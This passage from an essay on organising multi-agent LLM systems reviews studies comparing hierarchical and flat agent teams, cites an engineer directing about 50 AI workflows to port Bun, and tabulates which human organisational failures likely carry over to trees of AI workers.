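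The largest gains were on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, where GPT-5 mini scored 31% alone, 29% in a flat team and 63% in the hierarchy. Some of the questions have no answer. The single models never reported this and the flat teams rarely did, while the hierarchy did so for roughly 20 to 35% of these questions. The score also counts overlapping words, so a correct but long answer loses points. Some of the gain may therefore come from formatting answers better and abstaining more often. The hierarchy also used between 4 and 22 times as many tokens as a single model, so it could do much more reasoning.

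Dochkina (2026) found in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* that 16 agents did better without a coordinator. In the best arrangement, agents took turns in a fixed order, read everything earlier agents had produced and chose their own role, or none. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this scored 0.875 on a scale from 0.25 to 1, compared with 0.767 when a coordinator assigned roles and the others then worked in parallel. The differences were similar with two other models. In a separate test with less structure, free choice of roles helped Claude slightly and hurt a weaker model. The tasks were artificial, and another AI model graded the answers.

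Hierarchy means different things in the two studies. Dochkina's coordinator made a plan before seeing any work, while the company in Wang and colleagues' study reviewed drafts before it answered. In both winning arrangements, agents worked in a fixed order and built on what others had finished. But the sixteenth agent in Dochkina's sequence reads fifteen earlier contributions, so it isn't a bounded-context worker. Her result suggests that shared context is valuable, and a tree removes most of it.

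She also tested Shah's point about size, though only up to 256 agents and on her easiest tasks. Quality was 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256, and about 45% of the agents in the largest group chose to do nothing. Adding agents caused no visible harm, but quality had little room to improve.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tried six ways of combining models on five tests. None clearly beat the best single model, though each result rests on only ten questions. They also varied which agent was officially accountable for the result. The choice mattered only when it changed which model did the work, and the best choice differed between model families. Being accountable apparently doesn't motivate an AI worker the way it might motivate a human manager. Copies of a model can easily share a protocol, but someone may have to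 test it again for each new model.

None of these experiments used a deep tree of workers who each saw very little. HiddenBench comes closer in one respect, because each group member held different facts.

### Fifty workflows and one engineer

In July 2026 a much larger project provided a more practical example. One engineer, Jarred Sumner, directed about 50 AI workflows that ported Bun, a program he had created to run JavaScript code. This is evidence that one person can direct a great deal of AI work.

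Porting a program means rewriting it without changing what it does. The old version therefore showed how the parts fit together, and anyone could run both versions and compare the results. Sumner also knew the program well enough to act as integrator. The port is more like de Prony's tables, where experts had settled the method before the human computers began, than like designing a new program. It is evidence for factored execution, but leaves open whether the workflows could have designed Bun in small pieces.

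### Which failures carry over

This table lists failures from human organizations, their causes, and what is likely to happen to them in a tree of AI workers:

| Human failure | Cause | AI workers probably |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers reverse a warning to please a customer | They have interests of their own | Remove it, if training gives them no other aims |
| A new procedure takes years to spread | Each person has to learn it separately | Remove it, because copies can use the same instructions |
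| A firm keeps an outdated division of labour | Habits and departments | Partly remove it, but someone still has to notice the problem |
| Nobody reports a crucial reading | The people who took it don't know it matters | Keep it |
| Two parts need to change together, and neither team sees this | The split separates them | Keep it, though trying other splits is cheaper |
| The person in charge can't read everything | One person's time is limited | Keep it, and worsen it as the tree grows |
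| Standards slip a little with each decision | People compare each case only with the last one | Keep it, and worsen it if workers never see the original standard |
| A persuasive error reaches the top | Readers can't check what they pass on | Worsen it, if all copies fall for the same argument |
| Two people check a result and both miss the mistake | They share a source or a habit | Worsen it, because copies share nearly everything |
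| Experience disappears when people leave | Nobody wrote it down | Worsen it within a project, because every worker is new, unless good notes make up for this |
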